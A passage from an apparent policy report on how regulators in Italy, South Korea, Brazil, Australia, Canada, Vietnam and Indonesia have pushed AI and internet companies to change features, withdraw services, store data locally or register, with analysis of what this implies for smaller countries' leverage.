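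On April 11 the Garante listed nine conditions, which it sets out in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later decision to fine the company. OpenAI had until April 30 to meet the first seven. It reported on April 28 that it had done so, and ChatGPT reopened in Italy that day. The company had:

- explained in its privacy policy and help pages how it used personal data to train models
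- put links to the policy where people would see them before signing up
- given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data or asking for its deletion
- let people ask for the deletion of false information about them, while it went on studying how to correct such errors
- named "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for training
- offered users a form to keep their conversations out of training
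- asked for users' ages, turning away those under 13 and requiring those from 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had consented

OpenAI applied many of its changes to ChatGPT across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the Garante said some of the new information was also available to users elsewhere. The age check was for users in Italy.

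Around the same time, OpenAI gave all users worldwide a switch that turned off their chat history and kept new conversations out of training, along with a tool for downloading their data. Its announcement, *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*, describes the switch as an easier alternative to the existing opt-out and doesn't mention Italy. The timing makes it plausible that Italy influenced the changes, but business customers were also asking for more control over their data, and OpenAI announced a product for them in the same post.

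The remaining two conditions went less smoothly. OpenAI was supposed to agree on a public information campaign with the Garante, but it placed advertisements in two newspapers and gave an interview to one of them. The Garante objected strongly that nobody had consulted it. The other condition was stricter age checks. In September 2023, OpenAI told the regulator that it would hire Yoti, a company that could scan a user's identity document or estimate their age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years.

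### The question Italy didn't press

The Garante came closer than the other regulators to requiring changes to the model itself. If OpenAI had no legal basis for training on Italians' personal data, one possible remedy was to make it remove the data and retrain the model. That would have been very expensive and would have changed ChatGPT for users everywhere.

The Garante's April conditions let ChatGPT reopen without a new model. OpenAI had to stop citing its contract with users as its legal basis for processing personal data and rely on either consent or legitimate interest. It chose legitimate interest, which let it continue without asking each person first. For false statements, the Garante accepted deletion if correction was technically impossible.

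OpenAI also told the Garante that it limited personal data in training, for example by leaving out websites that contained a lot of it. Those limits would count as step 4 if the Italian order had caused them. But OpenAI drafted its data protection assessment on February 24, 2023, almost a month before the leak, so at least some of this work was already under way.

### A fine that didn't survive

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to the regulator, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had given people too little information and had not checked users' ages. It also penalized the company for failing to run an earlier campaign in 2023.

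The court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and annulled the whole decision a year later on jurisdictional grounds (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on February 15, 2024, after the Garante opened its case for a fine but before it reached a decision. The court held that the case should then have moved to Ireland. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that were over by that date, and had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction and didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

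*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, criticizes this reasoning because Ireland may be unable to punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there, which may leave nobody able to punish it. The article's example is DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating and which has no EU base. If DeepSeek opened one and got it recognized a month before the first fine, all the pending cases could collapse.

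The fine had been the only final decision of its kind in Europe against a generative AI service, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The emergency order of 2023 produced changes in four weeks, while the fine took another year and a half and was then overturned in court. Regulators keep their emergency powers after the judgment, because the GDPR lets any affected national authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. In Italy, temporarily stopping a service may therefore be easier than punishing the company behind it.

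### DeepSeek leaves the Korean app stores

DeepSeek's chatbot became very popular in South Korea in January 2025, and the Personal Information Protection Commission began examining it within weeks. New downloads stopped on February 15. News reports called this a ban, but Nam Seok, a commission official, said DeepSeek had recognized its shortcomings and suspended downloads voluntarily, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*. The suspension may not have been fully voluntary, since the commission was already investigating.

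The suspension was also partial. People who already had the app could keep using it, according to DW's *DeepSeek* (2025), and the website stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025).

The commission found that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent. This may have affected about 1.5 million Koreans, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The data included users' prompts, which DeepSeek sent to a cloud service owned by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it used the service to improve security and the app's interface, but the commission replied that this didn't require sending the prompts.

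During the inquiry, DeepSeek wrote a privacy policy in Korean, introduced an age check and, on March 17, began letting users refuse to have their prompts used for training. It stopped sending prompts to the ByteDance service on April 10, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), though Asia Business Daily gives the date as March 10. DeepSeek also removed a statement that it collected users' typing patterns, which it said it had never done. If so, removing the statement did not change what it collected.

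Lee (2025) reported in *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* that the company formally accepted the commission's recommendations in late April. Under Korean procedure, this gave the demands to correct clear violations the force of an order. The app returned on April 28, after 72 days, with separate terms for South Korea that let users refuse the transfer of their data abroad. The commission had also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent abroad, but an official said on the day the app returned that the deletion had not been verified, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

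South Korea deserves most of the credit for the Korean terms, since they refer to its privacy law. But DeepSeek had already written additional terms for Europe, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged* reported. That revision had no opt-out from training. DeepSeek added the opt-out only during the Korean inquiry, so Korean pressure is a likely cause, but European regulators were asking questions too.

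### The changes on the scale

The grades in the table are based on where each change applied. They don't measure how much of each worldwide change was due to the country that cut off access.

| Service | Change | Where | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Image editing for paying users only | Worldwide | 3 |
| Grok | No edits that undress real people | Worldwide | 3 |
| Grok | Image feature geoblocked | Where the images are illegal | 2 |
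| Grok | Assurances on policies and incident response | Indonesia | 1 |
| ChatGPT | Switch for history and training; data download | Worldwide | 3 |
| ChatGPT | Fuller privacy information, linked before sign-up | Europe, partly elsewhere | 2 to 3 |
| ChatGPT | Forms for objection, deletion and opting out of training | Mainly Europe | 2 |
| ChatGPT | Age check | Italy | 2 |
| ChatGPT | New legal basis for training | Europe | 1 |
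| ChatGPT | Newspaper advertisements and interview | Italy | 1 |
| DeepSeek | Right to refuse transfers abroad | South Korea | 2 |
| DeepSeek | Training opt-out, age check, end of prompt transfers | South Korea, perhaps elsewhere | 2 to 3 |
| DeepSeek | Korean-language policy, corrected list of data collected | South Korea | 1 |

The opt-outs fit step 2 or 3 better than step 4, because a developer that loses a small part of its data still trains and tests its models in the same way. Step 4 is arguable, since the opt-outs keep some conversations out of future training.

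The companies could make every change in the table within weeks because each needed only a late fork. If a country blocks a service completely, the developer gains nothing by ignoring the law instead of leaving. But a block, like a higher fine, doesn't raise the most that the developer would spend to stay. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a country blocked a service and demanded a retrained model or a new test for dangerous abilities, in which case the developer might well stay away.

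### What a block costs the country

When OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy, all its users there lost access, including those who had no complaint about their privacy. ChatGPT was then four months old. A similar order would be far more disruptive once hospitals, schools and software firms had built their work around a service. A government's threat to keep a product blocked becomes less believable as its citizens come to depend on that product.

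Grok was easier to block because Malaysians who wanted a chatbot could use several others. Malaysia also limited the disruption by leaving the rest of X open. Blocking the whole network, as Brazil did in 2024, would have taken away a place where people get news and talk to each other.

The narrower block protected people less. A user in another country could still give Grok a photo of a Malaysian woman and post the result on X, where people in Malaysia could see it. The block only stopped people in Malaysia from using Grok, and they could evade it the same way they could evade geofencing. X's restriction on undressing real people in images dealt with both problems, as long as it worked. In this case, a smaller economy needed a worldwide change even to protect its own residents from a fault in a consumer product.

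Blocking an app also has little effect on other products that use the same model. A Korean firm that uses a foreign model through its API doesn't need the developer's app. To stop this, a regulator would have to find each such firm or cut their connection to the developer's computers. That would harm local businesses, many of which might be handling data properly.

Even cutting the connection wouldn't block a model with open weights. While DeepSeek's app was off the Korean stores, the head of the privacy commission, Goh Hak-su, said that companies should be encouraged to use open-source models, as long as the authorities watched for security problems. Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply* lists DeepSeek's model among the leading examples of such models. His position was consistent, because a company that runs the model on its own computers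 doesn't have to send anyone's prompts to China. But removing the app wouldn't stop such copies from running, so it wouldn't have been enough if the commission had been worried about what the model could help people do.

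## Withholding features or leaving a country

Governments cut off Grok, but a developer can also stop serving a country by choice. It may find a rule too expensive to follow, or hope that annoyed users will get the rule changed. It will usually prefer to withhold one feature rather than its whole service.

### How a service recognizes a country

The quickest check uses the connection's internet address. Databases match addresses to countries, so a server can refuse a user before the login page loads. This also blocks visitors. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns travelers that they may have trouble logging in from a country the company doesn't serve. Some still have trouble after they return home, until they clear their browser's cookies.

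Developers also check customers' phone numbers and payment methods. Anthropic requires people to be physically in a supported location and to have a phone number from one, according to its article *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. It also tells customers whose cards fail to make sure that the billing address matches the card's country of origin. OpenAI blocks customers whose payment method comes from an unsupported country. People in unsupported regions may not find the Claude app in Apple's or Google's app store.

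A phone number's country code can also exempt people from a restriction. In January 2026, Meta barred rival general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp. It exempted people with Brazilian numbers after Brazil's competition agency objected (TechCrunch, *After Italy, WhatsApp excludes Brazil from rival chatbot ban*). Italians already had a similar exemption. This case is step 2 on the scale from 0 to 4.

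These checks are cheap to run because companies already collect the information to bill customers and prevent fraud. Finding out who owns a business customer costs more. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 percent owned by firms from unsupported regions. Chinese firms, among others, had been getting access through subsidiaries abroad, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

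### Getting around the checks

Anyone can hide their internet address with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server in another country. Someone who already has a free account may need nothing else. A new user may also have to borrow or rent a foreign phone number, and a paying customer needs a card that the company accepts.

Some location checks leave gaps. Google's Colab service lets people run code on remote computers, and Google applies its regional restrictions to Colab users based on where the remote computer is. A person in an excluded country could therefore pass the check if the assigned computer were in the United States.

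Programmers in Italy adapted quickly to four weeks without ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Google searches for tools to get around the restriction rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The study doesn't show how many of the programmers went back to ChatGPT, and some may have learned to manage without it.

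Evasion weakens a developer's threat to leave, since the most determined users can keep the service.

### Where the developers don't sell

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish lists of the places they serve. The table compares OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's list for AI Studio and the Gemini API, its tools for software developers. These versions date from April to June 2026, after the South Korean and Vietnamese AI laws took effect.

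| Places | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini API and AI Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Vietnam, Malaysia, Indonesia, Australia, Canada, Brazil | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Sudan, Yemen | Yes | No | Yes |

The companies give few reasons for individual exclusions. OpenAI doesn't publish a separate list of places where its API is unavailable. Anthropic attributes its exclusions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" without saying which risk applies where.

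Sanctions and security policy explain most of the second row. The United States has long restricted trade with Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Anthropic says it is concerned that the Chinese government can make companies share data or help its intelligence services, and that Chinese firms will use Claude's answers to train competing models.

Local AI law explains little about which places are left out. Hong Kong has no general AI law, yet it is missing from all three lists. China does regulate chatbots, but OpenAI had already excluded the country when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, nine months before China's rules on generative AI took effect.

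All three companies are subject to US law, so the differences between their lists also suggest that company policy affects which places they include. Some omissions may have no legal reason. Google lists French Guiana and Réunion but not Guadeloupe or Martinique, although all four are part of France and subject to EU law. It also recommends that people in unlisted places try the same models through its business cloud service, so it doesn't always refuse to sell in places it leaves off the list.

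When Anthropic expanded Claude to 95 countries in October 2023, it left out Canada, where Google's chatbot Bard was also unavailable, VentureBeat reported. These omissions are harder to explain, because ChatGPT was available there and Canada had only a draft AI law, which later died in Parliament. Google's chatbot arrived in February 2024, just over two months after the company settled a dispute with the government over payments for news. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish one. Claude became available in Canada in June 2024.

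### Meta's suspension in Brazil

Brazil is a clearer case of a legal order followed by a withdrawal. From June 26, 2024, Meta's new privacy policy allowed it to train AI on public posts on its services. On July 2 the national data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop doing so.

The ANPD objected partly to unequal treatment, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*. Meta had told Europeans about the change by email and in its apps, while Brazilians had to find it on a privacy page and then take eight steps to reach the opt-out form. The ANPD also doubted that Meta could rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent, because public posts can reveal someone's religion, politics or sexuality. It found no sign that Meta had considered how the training would affect children.

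Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* puts the fine for disobeying the order at 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000 at the time. A year of fines would have cost Meta about $3.3 million, which is trivial for a company its size. Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider and promised improvements, but gave no dates. On July 10 the ANPD upheld the order and gave Meta five more working days to submit a plan.

A week later, Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil. Brazil is a large market, with more than 200 million people and more WhatsApp users than any country except India, according to Reuters' *Meta decides to suspend its generative AI tools in Brazil* (2024). In a statement reproduced by Verdict, Meta said it was pausing features that were already live while it answered the ANPD's questions.

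The order concerned training, so Meta could presumably have kept running tools it had already trained. It may have worried that the regulator would object to the tools next, or it may have wanted Brazilians to notice what they were losing because of the dispute. The public statement fits either explanation.

The ANPD lifted the general suspension on August 30 after approving Meta's plan. Meta agreed to notify users at least 30 days before using their data and to make the opt-out easier, including for people with no account. Meta started sending the notices on September 3, as Reuters' *Brazil* (2024) reported. The Meta AI chatbot launched in Brazil on October 9, according to Reuters' *Meta's AI chatbot to be available in new markets including Brazil, UK* (2024). That was 12 weeks after the suspension and 11 weeks after the chatbot reached Argentina, Mexico and several other Latin American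 countries.

Meta and the ANPD both compromised. Meta could again train on adults' posts without first asking for consent, and the ANPD left the question of legitimate interests to its continuing inquiry. But Brazilians got the kind of notice that Europeans had already received, and the ban on using data from anyone under 18 remained.

Most of these changes are step 2. Two affected training itself. Meta had to leave out minors' data, and it promised to replace identifying details with pseudonyms during pre-training, the first stage of training. Removing one group's posts from a huge collection changes a model very little, and the ANPD's decision didn't explain how Meta would do it. Still, a privacy regulator in a smaller economy obtained a commitment about training data, something neither Vietnam's nor South Korea's AI law has yet produced. The commitment protects privacy but doesn't affect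 testing for dangerous abilities.

### Longer delays in Europe

Meta and Apple have also held AI features back from the EU, a market neither can realistically leave. CPO Magazine concluded in 2024 that some leading companies would rather withdraw AI tools from major markets than change their training methods. Meta's response in Brazil only partly fits that description, since the company accepted some limits on training.

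Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features on European iPhones because of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors. The features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones about five months later, with the law still in force. Apple is not a frontier developer, but the case shows the law's effect unusually well because the act covered the iPhone's operating system and not the Mac's, and Europeans could use the features on a Mac from October.

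Meta launched its Meta AI chatbot in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU in March 2025. Privacy law caused part of the delay. In June 2024 Ireland's regulator asked Meta to postpone training on Europeans' posts, after campaigners filed complaints in 11 countries. But some of the 18-month gap was an ordinary staged launch, because the chatbot didn't reach Britain, which has a very similar privacy law, until October 2024.

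Meta made the first concession by launching a text-only version in Europe that it had not trained on European users' data. In May 2025, after improving its notices and objection form, it began training on adults' public posts with the Irish regulator's acceptance. The compromise closely resembles Brazil's, which suggests that a regulator doesn't need a market as large as the EU's to obtain similar terms.

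In July 2024 Meta also said it would withhold its next model from the EU, calling the regulatory environment there "unpredictable". Meta planned to publish the model's weights, and it couldn't geofence files that people can copy, so it used the license instead. Under the terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, people living in the EU and companies based there had no rights to the versions that interpret images. Europeans could still use products that others had built on those versions.

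These European delays are longer than Brazil's, although the decision model implied that companies would withhold features more readily from small countries. This is probably because the EU has imposed more rules that are expensive to follow. Few smaller economies have yet given a developer a strong reason to withhold anything.

### Facebook drops the news in Australia

Disputes over payment for news are the best test of a threat to leave, because large platforms made the threat openly and one carried it out. In early 2021 Australia was about to pass a law requiring designated platforms to bargain with news publishers. If they couldn't agree, an arbitrator would choose one side's final offer.

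Google told an Australian parliamentary committee in January 2021 that it might have to withdraw its search engine from the country. It then signed deals with several large publishers and stayed. Facebook, Meta's social network, blocked news for Australian users on February 18. The block also removed the pages of health departments and emergency services during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Facebook restored the news after eight days. In return, the government amended the law. Before designating a platform, the responsible minister now had to give it a month's notice and consider whether it already contributed to Australian journalism through commercial deals. The amendments also gave the parties time for mediation before any arbitration.

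Australia never designated either company, so neither faced arbitration. Both still paid publishers, and Facebook's deals were worth an estimated A$70 million a year. The weakness of the compromise became obvious in March 2024, when Meta announced that it would not renew its deals. If the government had then designated Meta, the company could have blocked news again.

In August 2026 Australia passed a levy that platforms can't avoid by removing news. Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn must pay 2.5 percent of their Australian advertising revenue unless they reach deals with eight news businesses (Stan, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, 2026). Money they spend on deals reduces the amount they owe (AdNews, *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament*, 2026). The levy doesn't cover AI platforms (AdNews, *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful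 improvement'*, 2026).

A platform that doesn't pay publishers can avoid the levy only by giving up its Australian advertising business. The levy is a share of local revenue, so it can't make Australia unprofitable for a company that keeps more than 2.5 percent of that revenue as profit. *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice* (Gray, 2026) reports that the White House called an earlier draft "foreign extortion", so the companies may still hope for help from the US government.

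### Canada's three years without news

Canada passed a similar bargaining law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August. Google also threatened to remove news links, but agreed in November to stay and pay C$100 million a year in exchange for an exemption. That was much less than the C$172 million or so a year that Canadian officials had estimated the law would cost Google.

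Google had more to lose than Meta from blocking news. People use search engines to find out what is happening, so removing news from the results would have damaged Google's main product. Facebook users mostly come for posts from friends, groups and entertainers. Traffic estimates from the research firms Similarweb and Data.ai showed little change in Canadians' use of Facebook in the first weeks of the block.

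Canadian publishers suffered much more. A year into Meta's block, the Media Ecosystem Observatory (2024), a Canadian research group, estimated in *Old News, New Reality* that news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Gains on other social networks didn't make up for this, and the outlets' total engagement was down 43 percent. These figures measure reactions, comments and shares, so they don't translate directly into lost readers or revenue.

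Meta was still blocking news links in early November 2026, according to *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026). By then the government seemed more eager than Meta to compromise. The two had been close to a deal before Canada's trade talks with the United States collapsed in August, according to a Politico report summarized in *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective, which distributes Google's money. In return it would have received an exemption from the law.

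Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, wouldn't discuss the talks. But MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) reported that he had recently said the Act and another media law "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would". Meta's public policy director in Canada, Rachel Curran, said the company hoped to bring news back by the end of the year through the trade talks. In *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, Heer (2026) read Curran's statement as a pressure tactic and expected Meta to restore news only if it didn't have to pay.

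Meta stayed in Canada and kept selling advertising there, but it withdrew the one feature that the law made expensive. After more than three years, Google had paid under the law but Meta had not.

### Mild laws or valuable markets?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all still serving South Korea and Vietnam after those countries' AI laws took effect. According to *Google rolls out Gemini in Chrome in seven new countries*, Google also brought its Gemini assistant for the Chrome browser to both countries in 2026, in the same rollout as Australia and Singapore, which had no comparable law. This gives no sign that the laws drove the companies away or delayed that product.

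The companies may have stayed because the laws require little of them or because the markets are valuable. If South Korea accounted for 1.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue, it would be worth about $740 million a year at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. The Korean act's maximum fine is about $20,000, so Anthropic would have stayed even if the market had been worth a thousand times less. Mild laws are therefore enough to explain why companies stay, and we can learn almost nothing from their staying about how much regulation they would accept.

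In 2025, Anthropic gave up revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars from Chinese-owned companies because it considered them a security risk. That was several times what it probably earned in South Korea that year. A developer might also give up revenue if a government demanded something the developer considered dangerous, such as access to a model's weights.

An expensive safety rule would more likely lead a developer to withhold its newest model. Suppose Malaysia required a costly test before the launch of any new model. A developer could keep its existing model running in Malaysia and launch the new one everywhere else. At first it would lose only the extra profit the new model would have earned there. Its losses would grow with each release it withheld, but only if a competitor took the test and offered Malaysians a better model. If every developer held back, Malaysian customers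 could reach the new models only through a VPN, and the government would be under pressure to drop the test.

A government might get around this problem with a charge modeled on Australia's news levy. It could charge developers a small share of their local revenue and waive the charge for any company that lets a public institute test its models. A developer that withheld its newest model would still owe the charge. If Australia supplies about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's revenue, as rough figures for 2025 imply, a 2.5 percent charge would have come to about $8 million a year at the company's revenue rate in the second quarter of 2026. That would probably be enough to persuade a developer to allow outside testing. But it is far less than the $210 million or so that one training run at South Korea's compute threshold would cost, so a developer would rather pay the charge than retrain a model.

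## Orders to store data locally and to register

Long before governments had AI laws, they often ordered foreign internet companies to keep users' data inside the country or to register with a ministry. Companies have been responding to such orders for about a decade, so their record is a useful guide to how frontier developers will treat the filing duties in newer AI laws.

### What a storage rule can demand

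Data localization is a legal duty to store certain data, or a copy of it, inside the country. Governments often combine it with other demands, and the cost of complying with each differs greatly.

| Demand | What a cloud service has to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A copy at home | Rent local storage and keep the copy up to date | Storage and some engineering |
| Storage only at home | Separate the country's users from the worldwide database | Rebuilding backups and fraud checks that rely on a single database |
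| Conditions on transfer | Get consent, sign contracts or file an assessment before sending data abroad | Legal work and the risk of a penalty |
| Processing at home | Run the service on computers in the country | For AI, scarce chips and a local copy of the model |
| An office | Open a branch or representative office | Salaries, taxes and staff whom the government can question or prosecute |

Storing text costs very little. If 10 million people each have 1,000 exchanges a year with a chatbot, and each exchange takes up 2 kilobytes, a year of exchanges takes up 20 terabytes. At an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, a local copy would cost about $500 a month. Images would take up much more space, but the developer would probably still spend more on engineers and lawyers than on storage.

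Local processing is much more expensive. If a prompt can't leave the country, the developer needs enough local chips to handle the busiest hour of the day, and many will be idle at night. A developer that can use data centers anywhere would use those chips to serve customers in another time zone.

### Vietnam's broad law and narrow decree

Vietnam's 2018 Cybersecurity Law required online services that handled Vietnamese users' data to store it in Vietnam. Foreign companies also had to open a branch or representative office there. The government took four years to issue detailed rules. In *Decree 53/2022*, Trinh (2022) expected the law to become enforceable in practice only when those rules took effect on October 1, 2022.

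Decree 53 required much less of foreign companies than the law had suggested. Vietnamese companies had to store the data locally regardless, but a foreign company had to do so only if it met all of several conditions, as the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2022) explained. The final decree also gave foreign companies 12 months to comply with an order, up from six, and let them choose the form of storage. HKBAV, a business association, noted that the decree set no specific penalties.

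On December 10, 2025, Vietnam's National Assembly passed a new cybersecurity law that kept the requirement to store data locally, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes revised cybersecurity law, retains data localization rules* (2025). The AI law it passed the same day has no such requirement. The cybersecurity law's requirement largely repeats the 2018 version, according to *Vietnam* by Murata, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). The cybersecurity law took effect on July 1, 2026, and the Government of Vietnam issued detailed rules on August 19 in *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026).

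Under the decree, a foreign company has to store data in Vietnam only after a series of events:

1. Someone uses its service to break the cybersecurity law.
2. The public security ministry's cybersecurity force notifies the company and asks it in writing, three times within six months, to help deal with the violation.
3. The company fails to comply fully, offers no remedy or obstructs the authorities.
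4. The minister of public security orders it to store data and open an office in Vietnam.
5. The company has 12 months to do both.

The company must then store the data for at least 24 months, in a form that lets it answer official requests promptly. The decree covers users' personal information and account data such as email addresses, phone numbers, credit card details and recent IP addresses. It doesn't list prompts separately, but a prompt describing the user's illness could count as personal information. The rule probably covers chatbots, because the decree applies to "online applications".

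A company that cooperates with the ministry's requests will not receive a storage order, so the order mainly punishes companies for refusing other requests, such as to remove a post or identify a user.

The fine for disobeying a storage order is only about $1,130 to $1,900, according to *Vietnam*, a guide to the new penalties by the law firm DFDL. But the government can also block a foreign company's service under a separate August decree if the company refuses to store data or open a required office, according to Bach (2026), *Vietnam to block non-compliant foreign digital platforms*.

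Vietnam's rules on sending data abroad carry larger fines. A company is fined 3 to 5 percent of its revenue in Vietnam if it sends personal data abroad without proper consent, a contract or adequate protection, and the data of a million or more people then leaks or is lost. According to DFDL, a company that hasn't filed an assessment of its transfers can be told to file one or stop providing the service. These rules apply to a developer that answers Vietnamese users from a data center abroad, even if it never receives a storage order.

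Other duties in Decree 333 also apply without an order. Online services must verify accounts, normally with a Vietnamese phone number, and keep activity logs for at least 12 months. They must hand over user information within 24 hours of a valid request, or within three hours in an emergency, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Vietnam issues new cybersecurity rules for domestic, foreign businesses* (2026). A developer could meet these duties by changing how it handles Vietnamese accounts, which is step 2 on the scale from 0 to 4.

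The rules may discourage foreign companies from setting up a Vietnamese subsidiary. According to Vietnam Investment Review (2023), the public security ministry told companies in December 2022 that branches and representative offices did not count as domestic enterprises, but it remained unclear whether foreign-owned Vietnamese companies did. If they do, a developer that sets up a subsidiary has to store data in Vietnam from the start, while a competitor that serves the country from abroad has to do so only if the government orders it to.

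There is little public evidence that foreign companies have moved data to Vietnam because of these rules. The ministry may have issued few orders, or companies may have complied quietly. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* (2026) suggests that what companies saw as a grace period in enforcement could be ending.

### Indonesia blocks Steam and PayPal

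Indonesia's registration rule, Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, had much clearer results. It requires foreign and domestic private online services to register with the communications ministry before operating in the country. In June 2022 the ministry called in well-known companies and warned that it would block even the largest if they had not registered by July 20, according to Baker McKenzie's *Indonesia* (2022).

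The ministry later extended the deadline to July 29. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon registered in the last days before it, according to *Indonesia blocks Yahoo, Paypal, gaming websites over licence breaches*, a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News. The ministry then blocked at least eight services that had not registered, according to Global Voices' *Indonesia blocks Yahoo, PayPal, and gaming websites over new licensing rules* (2022). They included Yahoo, PayPal, the game store Steam and its competitor Epic Games.

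The PayPal block quickly caused trouble because Indonesians couldn't access their money. By July 31 the ministry had reopened the service until August 5 and advised people to withdraw their funds. It also found that Xandr, a blocked advertising platform, didn't have to register, according to Tempo's *Communication Ministry Gives Chance to Blocked Online Platforms to Register*.

Indonesia unblocked Yahoo and Steam on the morning of August 2, about three days after the block began (Tempo's *Kominfo Unblocks Yahoo, Steam, CS:GO, and Dota* (2022)). Steam's owner, Valve, had registered by then, but Epic's store and Electronic Arts' Origin were still blocked, as GamesRadar's *Steam's Indonesia ban has been reversed* reported. The ministry had promoted registration through the US embassy in Jakarta, according to Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat's *Gov't Unblocks Paypal, Valve Corp, Yahoo* (2022).

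Registering is free and requires no change to the service, so it counts as nominal compliance. But it gives the ministry a named contact and a registration it can suspend. The regulation requires services to give officials access to data or systems for supervision, and to remove unlawful content within 24 hours, or four hours in urgent cases.

The ministry can use registration to press companies for data, as it did with TikTok. In September 2025 TikTok refused a request for data, citing its internal policies, and the ministry froze its registration, according to VOI's *TikTok PSE List Signs Frozen For Not Fulfilling Data Requests*. TikTok supplied the data within days, and the ministry lifted the freeze in early October. The app kept working throughout. For a company deciding whether to register, the burden therefore includes later requests for data as well as the form.

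### OpenAI registers after a warning

OpenAI put off registering in Indonesia for almost three years. When it introduced a paid version of ChatGPT in early 2023, an Indonesian official said it had to register if it wanted to earn revenue there (Marketing-Interactive's *ChatGPT risks ban in Indonesia if it fails to register*). It still had not registered by November 2025, when the ministry warned 25 services, including ChatGPT, Dropbox and Duolingo (VOI's *Komdigi Sends Letter to 25 Unregistered PSEs in Indonesia*).

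OpenAI had registered by January 26, 2026, about ten weeks after the ministry announced the warnings, according to the communications minister (Bernama, *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance*, 2026). In December 2025, the Indonesian tax office had also announced OpenAI's appointment to collect value-added tax on its sales in the country (Directorate General of Taxes, *Pajak Digital Capai Rp44,55 Triliun, OpenAI Ditunjuk Sebagai Pemungut PPN PMSE*, 2025). Tax may have given the company another reason to register, but the threat of a block is the simpler explanation for the timing.

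The ministry carried out its threat against other services. It had monitored 60 since May 2025, and most registered. In February 2026 it reported blocking three that hadn't responded or committed to registering, and it was helping seven others that had run into faults in the government's registration system, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Govt Blocks Three Private Tech Platforms Over Failure to Register as PSEs* (2026).

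The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, held out longer. The ministry asked it to register in November 2025, granted several extensions and then blocked its login page on February 25, 2026. In April the ministry gave it seven days to register and threatened to block Wikipedia entirely (ANTARA's *Indonesia gives Wikimedia 7-day deadline to register as PSE* (2026)). Wikimedia registered on April 30 (The Jakarta Post's *Wikimedia completes Indonesia registration under threat of ban* (2026)). It has no Indonesian sales to protect, so it presumably registered to keep its readers and volunteer editors there.

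In August 2026, OpenAI still had not given South Korea, which had suspended its fines, the form designating a local representative. Indonesia, a poorer market where people use AI less, got OpenAI to file its form by naming the company and threatening to block it.

### LinkedIn refuses to move its data

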